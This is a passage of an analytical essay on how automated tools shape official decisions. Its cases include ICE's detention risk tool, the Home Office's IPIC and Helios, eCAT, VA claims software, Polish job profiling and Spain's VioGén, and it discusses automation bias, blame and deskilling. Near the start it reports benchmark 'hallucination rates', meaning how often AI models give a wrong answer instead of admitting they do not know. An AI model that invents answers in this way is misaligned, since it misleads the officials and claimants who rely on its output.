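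These cases therefore show what happens when a court skips its review, not that judges read the errors and believed them. Lawyers noticed the problems and alerted the courts. Someone appealing a benefit decision without a lawyer is less likely to recognise a misquoted statute, though they might well notice a sentence falsely attributed to them.

Models differ greatly in how readily they invent an answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks them factual questions and publishes a "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, this is the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum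 effort, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

The rate is the proportion of wrong answers among the questions that a model either gets wrong or declines to answer, so a rate of 59 per cent does not mean that 59 per cent of all its answers are false. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. With a rate of 59 per cent, the first answers 236 of the other 400 wrongly and declines 164. With a rate of 4 per cent, the second answers 16 wrongly and declines 384. An official using the second model would have far fewer false facts to catch, even though both give the same number of correct answers. The test does not measure how accurately a model summarises a document it is given, so the percentages do not predict errors in asylum summaries.

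### Paper files and human witnesses

Officials believed false records long before computers supplied them. A clerk could write 600 instead of 60, a neighbour could lie to an inspector, and eyewitnesses have helped to convict innocent people. Australia's benefits agency also misallocated income before Robodebt. The University of Sydney's *The ghost of robodebt* (2025) describes income apportionment, a separate practice in which staff spread pay across fortnights when a payslip did not match the benefit calendar. The practice produced unlawful debts worth A$4.31 billion and affected almost three million people. The debts were 19 years old on average, so many predate Robodebt by a decade.

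It is fairer to compare a machine's facts with those officials would otherwise rely on than with perfect ones. If a face match leads police to the wrong man, the fair comparison is with the mistakes they would have made using only a witness's description. If a summary omits something, it is with a tired caseworker's reading of the long transcript. Machine errors can also be easier to find in bulk, because an agency can run a rule on 1,000 old cases and compare the results with payslips, whereas clerks' mistakes differ from file to file. The Australian department's 2014 analysis was a successful check of this kind, but the scheme went ahead anyway.

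The objection is weaker in a single case. Officials know that witnesses lie and forget, and hearings let them check for this. Some legal systems, by contrast, presume that a computer was working properly. If Ruth's employer had written, "She earned about $600 that fortnight, assuming she worked every week of the quarter," any competent referee would have asked whether she did. The software made the same assumption, but the referee saw only the $600.

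## How software limits the options and reasons open to officials

An official who notices a machine's mistake also needs a way to correct it. In October 2024 the UK Home Office, the ministry in charge of immigration, replaced its border-control database with a system called Helios. A dedicated team had corrected errors in the old system in real time. Helios users could not amend records themselves and had to report errors to whoever owned the original data. The Home Office gave them no dedicated way to make these reports, and it told them to leave out personal information, which made it almost impossible to identify whose record was wrong. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer change the records.

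The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, reprimanded the ministry two years later. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) reports that inaccurate records led border staff to wrongly detain people for extra checks.

The staff who sent those 87 requests knew the records were wrong, so they did not have automation bias. The design of the system stopped them from doing anything about the errors. Other designs restrict officials less visibly, for example by never recommending one of the lawful outcomes, or by requiring reasons only from officials who disagree with the software.

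### The US immigration detention tool

After an immigration arrest in the United States, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has 48 hours to make a first decision about custody. The law requires detention for some people, such as those with certain convictions. ICE can keep the rest in detention, release them on a bond of at least $1,500 or release them on conditional parole. The regulations require officers to judge each person's danger to the public and risk of absconding.

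Since 2013 officers have made these decisions with a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans 2020) describes how the software combines criminal history from an FBI database with the person's answers in an interview. The software adds up points to rate the person's danger and flight risk as low, medium or high, then converts the two ratings into a recommendation. The officer agrees or disagrees and has to give reasons only for disagreeing. A supervisor reviews the case and makes the final decision.

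ICE can change the results without a change in the law. It can alter the points for each factor, the severity assigned to each offence, the cut-offs between low, medium and high, or the recommendation attached to each pair of ratings. Two administrations used the last method to shorten the list of recommendations.

| Possible recommendation | From January 2013 | From February 2015 | From June 2017 |
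|---|---|---|---|
| Detain without bond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Detain, but allow release on a stated bond | Yes | No | No |
| Leave the decision to a supervisor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Release | Yes | Yes | No |

Officers kept the same legal powers throughout. Suppose an officer wanted to release a cook with no criminal record and a settled address. In 2014 the tool would probably have recommended release, and the officer could have agreed. In 2018 it would have recommended detention or left the decision to a supervisor. If it recommended detention, the officer would have had to disagree with the recommendation in writing to release the cook.

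### Releases before and after 5 June 2017

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, measured how release decisions changed after the software stopped recommending release on 5 June 2017. He used a regression discontinuity in time, which compares decisions made shortly before and shortly after a sudden change. People whom ICE arrested in late May should resemble those it arrested in mid-June. Because release rates may already have been rising or falling, Hausman estimated the trend on each side of the date and measured the jump between them. The jump shows the effect of the change if nothing else that affects releases changed abruptly at the same time.

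Releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10 per cent of decisions to around 5 per cent, so about 50 more people in every 1,000 cases stayed in detention.

The release rate fell even though officers had overridden the tool's release recommendations well over half the time. They almost never overrode a recommendation to detain, so changing release recommendations to detention could halve the release rate. Suppose the tool recommends release for 120 of every 1,000 people, and officers agree in 50 cases. Supervisors release another 50 people from the cases the tool leaves to them, for a total of 100. If the tool then recommends detention for all 120, and officers accept nearly every such recommendation, almost all of the first 50 releases disappear.

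ICE also made the tool refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often, so that it recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. It changed the flight-risk scores too, and Hausman could not separate their effect from that of the new recommendations. Because the data contained no demographic information, he also could not tell whether the change affected some nationalities more than others.

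### A nudge or an order

The new recommendations may have nudged officers towards detention. Agreeing took little effort, whereas releasing someone meant writing reasons that a supervisor would read. Or officers may have understood the change as an instruction from management and obeyed it.

The government described removing the release recommendation as a matter of policy. The Department of Homeland Security told the news site Quartz, in a statement that the ABA Journal quotes, that it did so to "better align" ICE's processes with an executive order. President Trump had signed the order early in his first term, and it called for an end to "catch and release". Supervisors also behaved as though the policy had changed. Hausman found that they became more likely to overrule officers who decided to release someone against the tool's advice.

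The pattern of overrides before June 2017 also counts against simple deference to the software, since officers who trusted it would have followed its recommendations both to release and to detain. In one criminal-court setting that Hausman cites, judges overrode 12 per cent of release recommendations and more than half of detention recommendations. Hausman knew of no other setting in which decision-makers virtually never overrode a recommendation to detain, and suggests that ICE officers' lack of independence may explain why they so rarely did. Unlike those officers, judges do not have a supervisor who can reverse a release the same day.

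The timing gives some support to the nudge explanation. If officers had only needed to know what the new president wanted, releases should have fallen soon after the order. They may have fallen somewhat then, because Koulish and Evans report that officers in New York began to disagree with the tool's recommendations in February 2017, and that this led to the June edit. But releases also dropped abruptly when the recommendations changed. The timing is not decisive, because officers could have read the edit itself as an instruction.

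One of Hausman's findings suggests that officers scrutinized the tool's recommendations too little, although obedience could also explain it. A tool that recommends detention for more than nine people in ten gives an officer very little information about any one of them. If officers were using it to judge risk, they should therefore have begun to override it much more often, but they did so only slightly more often.

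Training about automation bias might weaken the effect of a nudge, but it would not help an officer whose supervisor keeps reversing releases. Hausman suggests that agencies should be open about policy changes they make through software, as they should be about any others.

### How officers changed the tool

Officers' preferences had shaped the tool long before 2017. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, analysed 1.4 million ICE cases from 2012 to 2016, when the agency used 19 versions of the software. The Obama administration had meant the tool to nudge officers towards releasing more people, which many officers opposed. The administration responded to high rates of disagreement with the tool by adding, deleting and reweighting risk factors until the recommendations were closer to what officers and supervisors wanted.

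ICE officers came to disagree with the tool's ratings less often, especially when it rated someone a high danger to the public. Under version 2.3, used around the 2012 election, they disagreed with about 33 per cent of low ratings and 18 or 20 per cent of high ones (the paper gives both figures). Under version 6.3, used in 2015 and 2016, they disagreed with about 18 per cent of low ratings and fewer than 2 per cent of high ones.

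Koulish and Calvo call this gap punitive bias. Their statistical model allows for differences in caseload and in the mix of cases, but the gap could still partly reflect mistakes in the tool. If the tool tended to miss real dangers, a conscientious officer would also object mostly to low ratings. Changes within a single version are harder to attribute to such mistakes, because the scoring stayed the same. Under version 2.3, overall disagreement fell from 30 per cent to a little over 15 per cent in the year after the 2012 election. Under version 6.3, it rose from about 4 per cent to almost 14 per cent as the 2016 election approached. Changes in the mix of cases account for some of these shifts.

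A falling override rate can therefore mean that officials have learned to trust a tool, or that the agency has changed the tool to match their judgments. Suppose officers object to 33 out of every 100 low ratings. If the agency changes the scoring to rate 20 of those disputed cases medium risk, officers object to only 13 of the remaining 80 low ratings, or 16 per cent. The disagreement rate has halved although no officer has changed their mind, and 20 people have lost the rating most likely to get them released.

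ICE was still using the tool in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years. In those two years, the tool recommended detention for 339,478 people and ICE released 11,754 of them, or about 3 per cent, according to a review by the department's inspector general summarised in HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*. Inspectors sampled 266 of those releases and judged that officers and supervisors had not adequately justified 71 per cent of them. The office that oversaw the tool had closed in January 2017, and ICE had not given its job to anyone else.

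The risk-scoring tool probably matters less now. A July 2025 ICE memo said that people who had entered the country between official crossings must stay in detention without a bond hearing while their cases continue. Officers have little left to decide for anyone the memo covers, whatever the risk score. Over 300 judges had rejected the policy, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Rep. Jayapal (2026).

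### When only disagreement needs a reason

The Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, or IPIC, to help caseworkers choose which cases to work on. It applies fixed rules to immigration records and lists recommended next steps in order of priority. A caseworker accepts or rejects each recommendation.

Caseworkers must explain their decision if they reject the software's recommendation, but not if they accept it, so rejecting takes more work. They also have less time to change their decision if they wrongly accept a recommendation than if they wrongly reject one. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes these rules, drawing on documents that the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests.

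Suppose accepting a recommendation takes one minute and rejecting it takes five because the caseworker has to write an explanation. A caseworker who doubts 15 recommendations in a day can save an hour by accepting them all. Someone who is certain that a recommendation is wrong will probably write the explanation anyway. The extra work is more likely to affect decisions in cases where the caseworker is unsure, which most need a careful look.

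Asking officials to explain rejections helps the agency find faulty rules and discourages careless overrides of the kind that made most bail judges less accurate than an algorithm. Extra paperwork can also improve decisions directly. Hausman cites research by Mummolo, which found that after the New York police began to require more documentation for street stops, officers stopped fewer people and their searches found contraband more often.

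In New York, however, the extra work fell on officers who wanted to stop someone. With IPIC it falls on officials who disagree with the software, whether the recommended step would help or harm the migrant. With the American detention tool after June 2017, it fell on officers who wanted to release someone against the tool's recommendation. An agency that wanted to protect people from hasty enforcement could ask for reasons whenever an official takes a harmful step, whatever the software recommends.

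The effect of this unequal effort on decisions depends on how much explanation the agency expects. Kentucky's bail judges could reject the state's advice with a two-word reason, and they often did. IPIC's design gives caseworkers an incentive to accept its recommendations, but the design alone is not enough to tell how often that incentive changes their decisions. The Home Office could find out by requiring explanations for both accepting and rejecting recommendations in a random half of cases, then comparing acceptance rates between the two halves.

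The Home Office denies that its caseworkers simply accept what IPIC recommends. Its reply appears in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), which settled a dispute over one of the information requests. It said that IPIC only makes recommendations, and that the ministry encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Caseworkers who accept a recommendation must still enter the action in a separate casework system before anything happens. This weakens the criticism somewhat, because accepting a recommendation and acting on it also takes extra work.

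Privacy International and the Home Office also disagree about what IPIC is for. Privacy International says training materials mention recommendations about deportations and immigration bail conditions. The Home Office says IPIC recommends which case a caseworker should deal with next, and never whether to grant an application or bail. The ICO accepted the Home Office's account, but it was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the documents. It relied on the Home Office's explanations and user guides, which show how caseworkers should use IPIC and not how they do use it.

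Privacy International then complained to the ICO on 18 August 2025 about IPIC and a second tool, which the Home Office uses to review electronic monitoring. Computer Weekly reported that the legal submission ran to 94 pages. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* argues that migrants receive too little information about the tools and that human review may be so thin that some decisions are in effect fully automated. It gives no outcome. The ICO's reprimand over Helios concerned a different system. In October 2026, *Automated Discrimination*, Chiusi's (2026) report for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, still listed IPIC among the tools that the government was testing or using.

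### How eCAT shapes the explanation

Software can also affect what an official appears to have thought. Suppose Ruth's referee believes that the $600 is wrong, but the screen offers only "claimant error" and "fraud", and the referee cannot continue without choosing one. The referee chooses "claimant error" because it will harm Ruth less. A court later reads that the referee found Ruth had made a mistake, and cannot tell that the referee did not believe this.

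Talbert (2026) argues in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* that something similar could happen in American disability claims. The Social Security Administration requires the examiners who make first decisions on these claims to use its Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT). The regulations set out five questions: whether the applicant is working, whether the impairment is severe, whether it matches one on an official list of disabling conditions, whether the applicant can do their previous work, and whether they can do any other work. eCAT takes examiners through these questions in a fixed series of screens with required fields. It then turns their entries into the Disability Determination Explanation, a standard document that is the agency's official account of the decision. Judges who hear appeals rely heavily on such records.

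Talbert, a data scientist, worries about lawful arguments that examiners cannot enter on the screens. Such an argument will not appear in the explanation, so a judge will have no reason to ask about it. The judge may assume that the examiner considered the argument and found it weak.

Talbert's main example is a change in version 9.0 of eCAT. The agency announced in an administrative message that the software would stop examiners from "inadvertently" using Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00 to direct a decision. The rule concerns applicants who can still do heavy work. He points out that the agency changed how the rule worked in practice without amending the regulation.

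The word "inadvertently" suggests that examiners may have been applying the rule by mistake, in which case the software was helping them follow the law. The change would be troubling only if it also blocked proper uses of the rule. Talbert gives no example of an applicant to whom this happened and no figures on whether decisions changed. The example shows that the agency can prevent every examiner from using a line of reasoning at once, but not that it has used this power to change the law.

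### When a design change becomes a rule

American agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and let the public comment before it can bind anyone, a process known as notice and comment. Rules about an agency's own organisation and procedure are exempt. Courts deciding whether an agency should have followed the process look at whether its action binds people in practice, whatever the agency calls it. Talbert argues that some software passes this test. He would apply it when three conditions hold together:

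- Officials must use the system in decisions about benefits, liberty or other legally protected interests.
- The design limits the lawful reasoning open to them across many cases.
- The results become part of the official record that courts review.

Agencies would then have to disclose the main features of the design, such as the order of the screens and what an official must enter before moving on. They would also have to consider whether major changes need notice and comment. Talbert does not ask them to publish their source code.

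Talbert considers the American detention tool a stronger example than eCAT because ICE "eliminated an outcome option outright". This is an overstatement, since ICE eliminated only a recommendation and officers still released about 5 per cent of people. Officers remained free to depart from the tool's recommendation, but releases fell by half and supervisors increasingly reversed the officers who did depart from it. Hausman's evidence therefore supports Talbert's argument better than the eCAT message does, even though every option remained lawful and open to officers.

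Agencies can reply that paper forms and checklists have always put questions in a fixed order and left some out. No legislature has required public consultation on every question on a form. Structure can also help applicants, because an examiner who has to answer all five disability questions cannot jump from a diagnosis to a refusal, and a judge can see which answer decided the case. Talbert concedes part of this. He accepts that organising work is procedural and says that a system's effects matter more than whether it is digital.

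On paper, officials can write in a reason that a form doesn't list. With a paper version of the form, Ruth's referee could cross out both boxes and write "wage figure wrong" in the margin, where a court would see it. A required field in software can make this impossible. Florida's caseworkers could not get around their missing menu option, and Colorado's caseworkers typed in fictitious data, which left a false record. A free-text box can serve the same purpose as the margin if what the official writes there appears in the final explanation. A court or an auditor could test this by asking an examiner to enter an unusual but lawful reason and checking whether the explanation includes it.

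Agencies can also change software faster than paper forms, and the changes are harder to see. A new paper form can be just as restrictive, but anyone who has kept the old one can compare the two. Researchers had to file freedom of information requests to learn how ICE's tool scored people, and by the time they found out, the agency had replaced the scoring many times.

Those frequent revisions are also the best argument against Talbert's proposal. If ICE had needed public consultation for each of the 19 versions, it would have taken far longer to correct mistakes. Colorado's benefit claimants suffered because programmers were slow to fix faulty rules. Talbert would exempt minor changes, including adjusted thresholds, unless they limit the available reasoning or materially affect outcomes. But moving a cut-off from 6 points to 5 could reclassify thousands of people, and the agency may not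 know this when it makes the change. It could find out by running the new version on the previous year's cases, and then publish how many recommendations would change. Before June 2017, such a test would have shown that ICE's release recommendations would drop to zero.

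## How workload, blame and lost skill weaken human review

Officials who are free to enter any lawful answer can still approve a wrong one because they don't have time to find the mistake or because correcting it seems risky. *How Context Matters*, a study of a profiling tool in Polish job centres, argues that research on human oversight has focused on the limits of people's thinking and neglected conditions like these.

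### Forty claims in a day

At an imaginary benefits agency, deciding a claim takes 45 minutes, so each official decides ten in a 450-minute day. The agency buys software that drafts the decisions. Assuming that officials can review a draft in about 11 minutes, the agency raises the daily target to 40. But checking a draft against the file takes 25 minutes, so an official who checks every draft can finish only 18 claims a day. Checking all 40 would take more than two working days.

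An official who has to meet the target will sign some drafts after a glance. If a glance takes two minutes, the official can verify 16 claims in a day and will sign the other 24 unverified. Choosing the 16 carefully would help only if wrong drafts looked different from right ones, and Ruth's $600 looked like any other figure.

The tool in this example is worth having, since 18 checked claims a day is much better than ten. The agency erred by setting the target before it knew how long checking would take. Experiments have given mixed results on whether a heavy workload makes people trust machines more, but that hardly matters here, because even an official who distrusts every draft cannot verify 40 in a day.

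Real agencies also estimate savings early. Nevada's employment agency estimated review times before referees had used the drafting tool on live appeals. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), acting deputy chief information officer Robert Orifici told lawmakers that AI had cut the time to complete one kind of eligibility memo by up to 40 per cent, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *VA Modernization Effort Dramatically Cuts Benefits Claims Backlog*. The software links its entries to source documents, which should make them quicker to check. But 40 per cent is the best case, and the figure does not separate the time staff spend checking from the time spent writing.

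### The dispute over veterans' claims

VA pays monthly compensation to veterans for injuries or illnesses caused by their military service. A tool called Automated Decision Support searches a veteran's file for evidence and compiles a summary sheet. A claims processor then decides how disabled the veteran is. The War Horse, a news site that covers the military, reports that the tool is part of a $485 million contract with IBM.

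FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports that a House subcommittee heard conflicting accounts of VA's automation on 13 July 2026. Orifici said that a trained employee, "not AI or automation", decided every disability claim. Nikki Budzinski, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, replied that VA had lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025 and that its tools often produced incorrect information, leaving examiners feeling like unpaid software testers.

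The American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), a union that represents 320,000 VA employees, says in its *Statement for the Record* (2026) that software examines private medical records for 15 to 30 days before a processor can see them. The software then sometimes gets a veteran's claimed conditions wrong, adds information about conditions the veteran is not claiming, or marks a claim as ready for a decision when it is not. The union says that processors would have finished sooner by reading the records themselves. Processors also have daily quotas. Managers are supposed to lower the quota when the computer system crashes, but AFGE says that they do so inconsistently. Processors may get no reduction for time spent correcting a wrong summary, because that is not a crash.

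The union has an interest in protecting jobs, and VA has a reasonable case. By spring 2026 the department had cut the average wait from about five months to under three. A former VA automation director told The War Horse that gathering and understanding evidence had taken up about 86 per cent of the time a claim was pending. If software does that work well, processors should have more time to weigh the evidence.

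The accuracy figures alone do not show how the software affects decisions. In spring 2026 processors were deciding about 94 per cent of individual medical issues correctly, below VA's target of 98 per cent but above a low of 90 per cent. They processed only 84 per cent of whole claims correctly. A lower figure for whole claims is to be expected, because a claim with three issues, each with a 94 per cent chance of being right, has only about an 83 per cent chance of being right throughout. Accuracy had been close to 97 per cent in early 2022, before VA hired thousands of new processors who needed training. VA also imposed overtime of up to 25 hours a month in 2025. Because these changes could also have affected accuracy, isolating the software's effect would require comparing similar claims decided with and without it.

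Hogan (2026) reported in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* that in November, employees were still blaming an automated tool for mistakes that could delay or deny benefits.

VA OIG, the department's inspector general, found that software had already processed some claims from beginning to end, without a human decision. At least 8,000 automated decisions or letters left out findings in the claimant's favour, and VA reviewed the quality of automated claims less rigorously than traditional ones. *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026) makes clear that these claims concerned service-connected deaths, so they do not contradict what Orifici said about disability claims. VA is also exploring generative AI for preliminary decisions on disability claims. Thomas, chief scientist at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned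 that users may struggle to detect errors in such AI because even its designers may not fully understand how it produces its output.

In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT and security at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts to staff and contract support (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He was speaking of AI agents (software that carries out tasks by itself), not benefit rulings. He wanted agents to have minimal privileges and the department to monitor its networks continuously. At the same event, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection favoured keeping humans in the loop.

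### Blame for overriding, cover for agreeing

Officials who do find time to check may still hesitate to disagree with the tool, because they would have to defend a mistaken override alone. If they follow the tool and turn out to be wrong, they can say that anyone would have done the same.

This difference in blame can lead a sensible official to sign a decision that is probably wrong. A caseworker might find the blame for a mistaken override four times as bad as the blame for mistakenly following the tool. If there is an 80 per cent chance that the tool is wrong, the two risks are equal, because overriding carries a 20 per cent chance of the heavier blame and agreeing carries an 80 per cent chance of the lighter. The caseworker will therefore override only when more than 80 per cent sure that the tool is wrong, and will still agree with it when 70 per cent sure.

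This caseworker does not have automation bias. Asking officials for reasons only when they disagree with the system makes the problem worse. A supervisor who treated wrongly agreeing and wrongly disagreeing as equally serious would remove it. Protection from blame can also help defendants, as it may have done in Kentucky's bail decisions.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame despite having had little power to prevent the failure. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology instead of the person. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a valve had stuck open but the control panel showed only that the plant had sent the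 signal to close it. Many early accounts blamed the operators who misread the situation.

Officials can be protected when they follow a tool and still be blamed for its mistakes, because the protection and the blame come from different people at different times. Day to day, a supervisor asks about overrides, and officials who agreed with the tool have nothing to explain. After a scandal, a court or a journalist asks who made the decision and finds an official's signature on it. Most officials will worry more about the supervisor, whom they see every week, than about a scandal that may never happen.

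Orifici assured Congress that a trained employee decides every disability claim. That arrangement can reassure the public, but it also makes the employee answerable when the summary sheet leaves out a medical record. AFGE complains that VA staff are "punished for technological failures beyond their control", though its example is about quotas during system crashes, not wrong decisions.

The person closest to a decision is not always the one blamed for it. The corruption findings over Robodebt were against two former senior officials, not the caseworkers who had handled the debts.

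### What happens to skills that people stop using

In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial plants, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how operators can gradually lose the skills they need to take over from an automated system. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the system and step in when it fails. Operators keep their skills only by using them, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching may be out of practice when something goes wrong. The situation is then also likely to be unusual and to need more skill than normal.

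Watching is also hard to do well, because people cannot pay close attention for long to a display on which almost nothing happens. Bainbridge added that the first supervisors of an automated plant had usually learned to run it by hand, but their successors would not have. The most reliable systems might therefore need the most investment in training, because their operators would get the least practice.

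The argument applies fairly well to a referee who signs draft rulings. After several years, the referee may have lost the habit of working out from conflicting testimony what probably happened, and a newly hired referee may never have acquired it. Bainbridge also argued that when a computer is used because it decides better than people do, the people checking its decisions can judge whether an answer looks acceptable but not whether it is correct.

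Some of the best recent evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had introduced software to point out possible growths during bowel examinations. They compared examinations that doctors carried out without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after.

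The study was observational, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The clinics also carried out many more examinations in the second period, and tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. Three months is a short time to lose a skill, so the doctors may instead have become used to waiting for the software's prompt. An agency could correct that habit more easily than it could restore lost knowledge, for example by having staff handle some cases unaided every week.

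It is also unclear how far a result about spotting growths on a screen applies to weighing evidence about a claimant. A tool may even improve some skills, as the notes of the child-protection teams in Grimon and Mills's trial suggest.

New staff are a more immediate problem for veterans' claims. AFGE says trainees listen to weeks of online teaching and study sample files as PDFs before they can use the claims system. One processor told the union that some claims needed ten workarounds for faults caused by software updates. New staff who are still learning these workarounds will find it hard to notice what a summary has left out.

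### Override rates in Poland and Spain

Time and blame both seem to have affected human review in Polish job centres. From 2014, a tool sorted unemployed people into three groups according to their supposed "employment potential". It scored 24 answers, of which 8 came from existing records and 16 were entered by a counsellor during an interview. The tool put about a third of people in the lowest group, which had almost no access to training, subsidised jobs or other help.

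Counsellors could change the group, but they had to type a reason, and an on-screen warning reminded them that the system recorded every change. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, reports 2015 ministry figures showing that they did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases. Yet nearly half of counsellors (49.3 per cent) had changed a group at least once. The two figures are compatible because the average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people, so 0.58 per cent would be one or two changes each. In later work, the same researchers put corrections at under 4 per cent.

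AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff mostly lacked time to consider the results in detail and feared trouble with supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask.

Counsellors also had no clear standard for calling a result wrong. The ministry had adjusted the formula so that about 60 per cent of people would fall into the middle group, partly for budgetary reasons. Because the groups were set this way, a counsellor might know that a client needed help but could hardly show that the software had put the client in the wrong group.

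Counsellors used much of their judgement in deciding which answers to record, so the low override rate does not prove that they had stopped using it. An unemployed man might say that he would commute for three hours a day if the pay were good enough. The counsellor had to decide whether to record him as willing, and the man could not see which box the counsellor ticked. Homelessness was not among the 22 listed obstacles to finding work, so one counsellor entered "too much competition" for some homeless people. Choices like these could change the score without an override.

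The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes research on child-welfare caseworkers who had to use a tool that scored children's mental health needs and helped set foster parents' pay. Good foster homes were scarce, so the caseworkers often manipulated the scores to raise the pay. An agency that counted only overrides would have missed this and concluded that the caseworkers were following the tool.

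Poland abolished its profiling tool in 2019 because of problems with its legal basis and performance, not because counsellors had reviewed its results badly. The Constitutional Tribunal had ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have specified which personal data the tool could use. The state audit office had also found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and 80 per cent of local job centres wanted it changed.

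Police in Spain use a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer asks her a series of questions, and the software rates her risk of further abuse. The rating determines her protection, from occasional discreet checks at the lowest level to measures such as an alarm button at the highest, so a wrong rating can be fatal. Police can override the rating but accept it about 95 per cent of the time, according to officials cited in *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times report published by The Star.

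Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit that began in 2021, gives the same 95 per cent figure and concludes that Spain was leaving the decision to an algorithm. But AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes the figure to a 2014 study, so the repeated figure may come from a single old measurement. The figure is also not enough to support the audit's conclusion, because officers who thought carefully about every case would still accept most ratings if most were reasonable. Judging whether they were reasonable requires evidence about the individual cases.

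A judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed found that the system had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. If VioGén gives most women low ratings, many victims will have had one even if the ratings rank danger correctly, so a careful officer would not necessarily have overridden all 55. According to the interior ministry, 8 per cent of women rated at negligible risk and 14 per cent of those rated at low risk reported further harm. Those two ratings are in the right order, but "negligible" is a poor description of a one-in-twelve chance, and it gives an officer little reason to check the rating.

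In January 2025 the Spanish government announced a major overhaul of VioGén, its domestic violence system (The Star, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025). The new version, VioGén 2, removed the lowest risk rating, so an officer who simply accepts the result now gives every woman at least the protection set for low risk.

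## When the machine's finding becomes the official finding

A Spanish police officer who doubts a VioGén rating can change it on the spot, but a finding of fact is harder to undo. Once Ruth's referee signs a ruling that she earned $600 in the second fortnight, the agency can recover the money, and any court that later hears her case will start from that figure. If the figure came from software and the referee never looked into it, the software has supplied a finding that the law requires a person to make.

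### How factfinding authority moves

In practice, an account of the facts has factfinding authority if it stands unless someone overturns it. A witness's testimony that a traffic light was red lacks this authority, because the judge still has to decide whether to believe it. If the judge finds that the light was red, that finding binds the parties unless they persuade a higher court to set it aside.

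To apply the same test to a tool, one asks what it would take to overturn its output and who would have to do it. The $600 figure has little authority if a referee can set it aside after reading one letter, but a great deal if it stands until Ruth produces payslips from a job she no longer had.

| Position of the output | In Ruth's case | What would overturn it | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
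| One source among several | The $600 appears in the file beside her bank statements and her employer's letter | Better evidence in the file | The referee, as part of deciding the case |
| A presumption | The agency treats the $600 as correct until someone disproves it | Proof that she earned something else | Ruth |
| A draft finding | A draft ruling states that she earned $600 | An edit before the referee signs, or an appeal afterwards | The referee, then Ruth |
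| The only record | Her employer has closed, and nothing but the $600 survives | Perhaps nothing | Ruth, who has no means of doing it |

The same output can move from one row of the table to another. Robodebt used the same tax data as before, but presumed that averaged income was correct instead of treating it as a reason to ask questions. A draft finding gains most of its authority when it is signed. Until then, the referee can delete the sentence in a few seconds, but afterwards Ruth has to appeal. The last row describes the American benefit systems that kept a caseworker's conclusions and discarded what the claimant had said.

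This test does not measure accuracy, since an agency could treat an excellent database as one source among several and a poor one as conclusive. It also does not depend on what officials privately believe. Officials keep their legal power, because no statute makes the software a factfinder and their names are still on the rulings. The people who gain influence are those who chose the software's assumptions, such as whoever decided to spread a quarter's wages evenly over thirteen weeks.

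### The argument, premise by premise

The worry about draft findings can be set out as an argument:

1. The law gives the finding of fact to an official.
2. The official adopts the tool's output without ascertaining the facts.
3. Courts that hear a later challenge defer to the official's finding.
4. The tool's output therefore gains a protection that nobody granted it.

Statutes usually name the decision-maker, so few people would dispute that the law gives the finding to an official. The evidence on whether officials adopt a system's output without establishing the facts differs from one office to another. Colorado's child-protection teams disputed their risk scores, while counsellors in Polish job centres changed very few of their tool's results. Lack of time can lead officials to adopt output unchecked even without automation bias.

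How much deference an official's decision gets depends on the kind of appeal. A tribunal that rehears the whole case does not have to defer to the first official, so Australian tribunal members could reject averaged income as often as they did. Courts that only review a decision usually defer, partly because they assume that the official weighed the evidence. They still defer when that assumption is wrong, because they see an ordinary signed ruling.

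Even when the official did no checking, some deference to the finding is justified, because retrying facts takes time and money and people need disputes to end. But these reasons alone don't justify as much protection as the finding receives.

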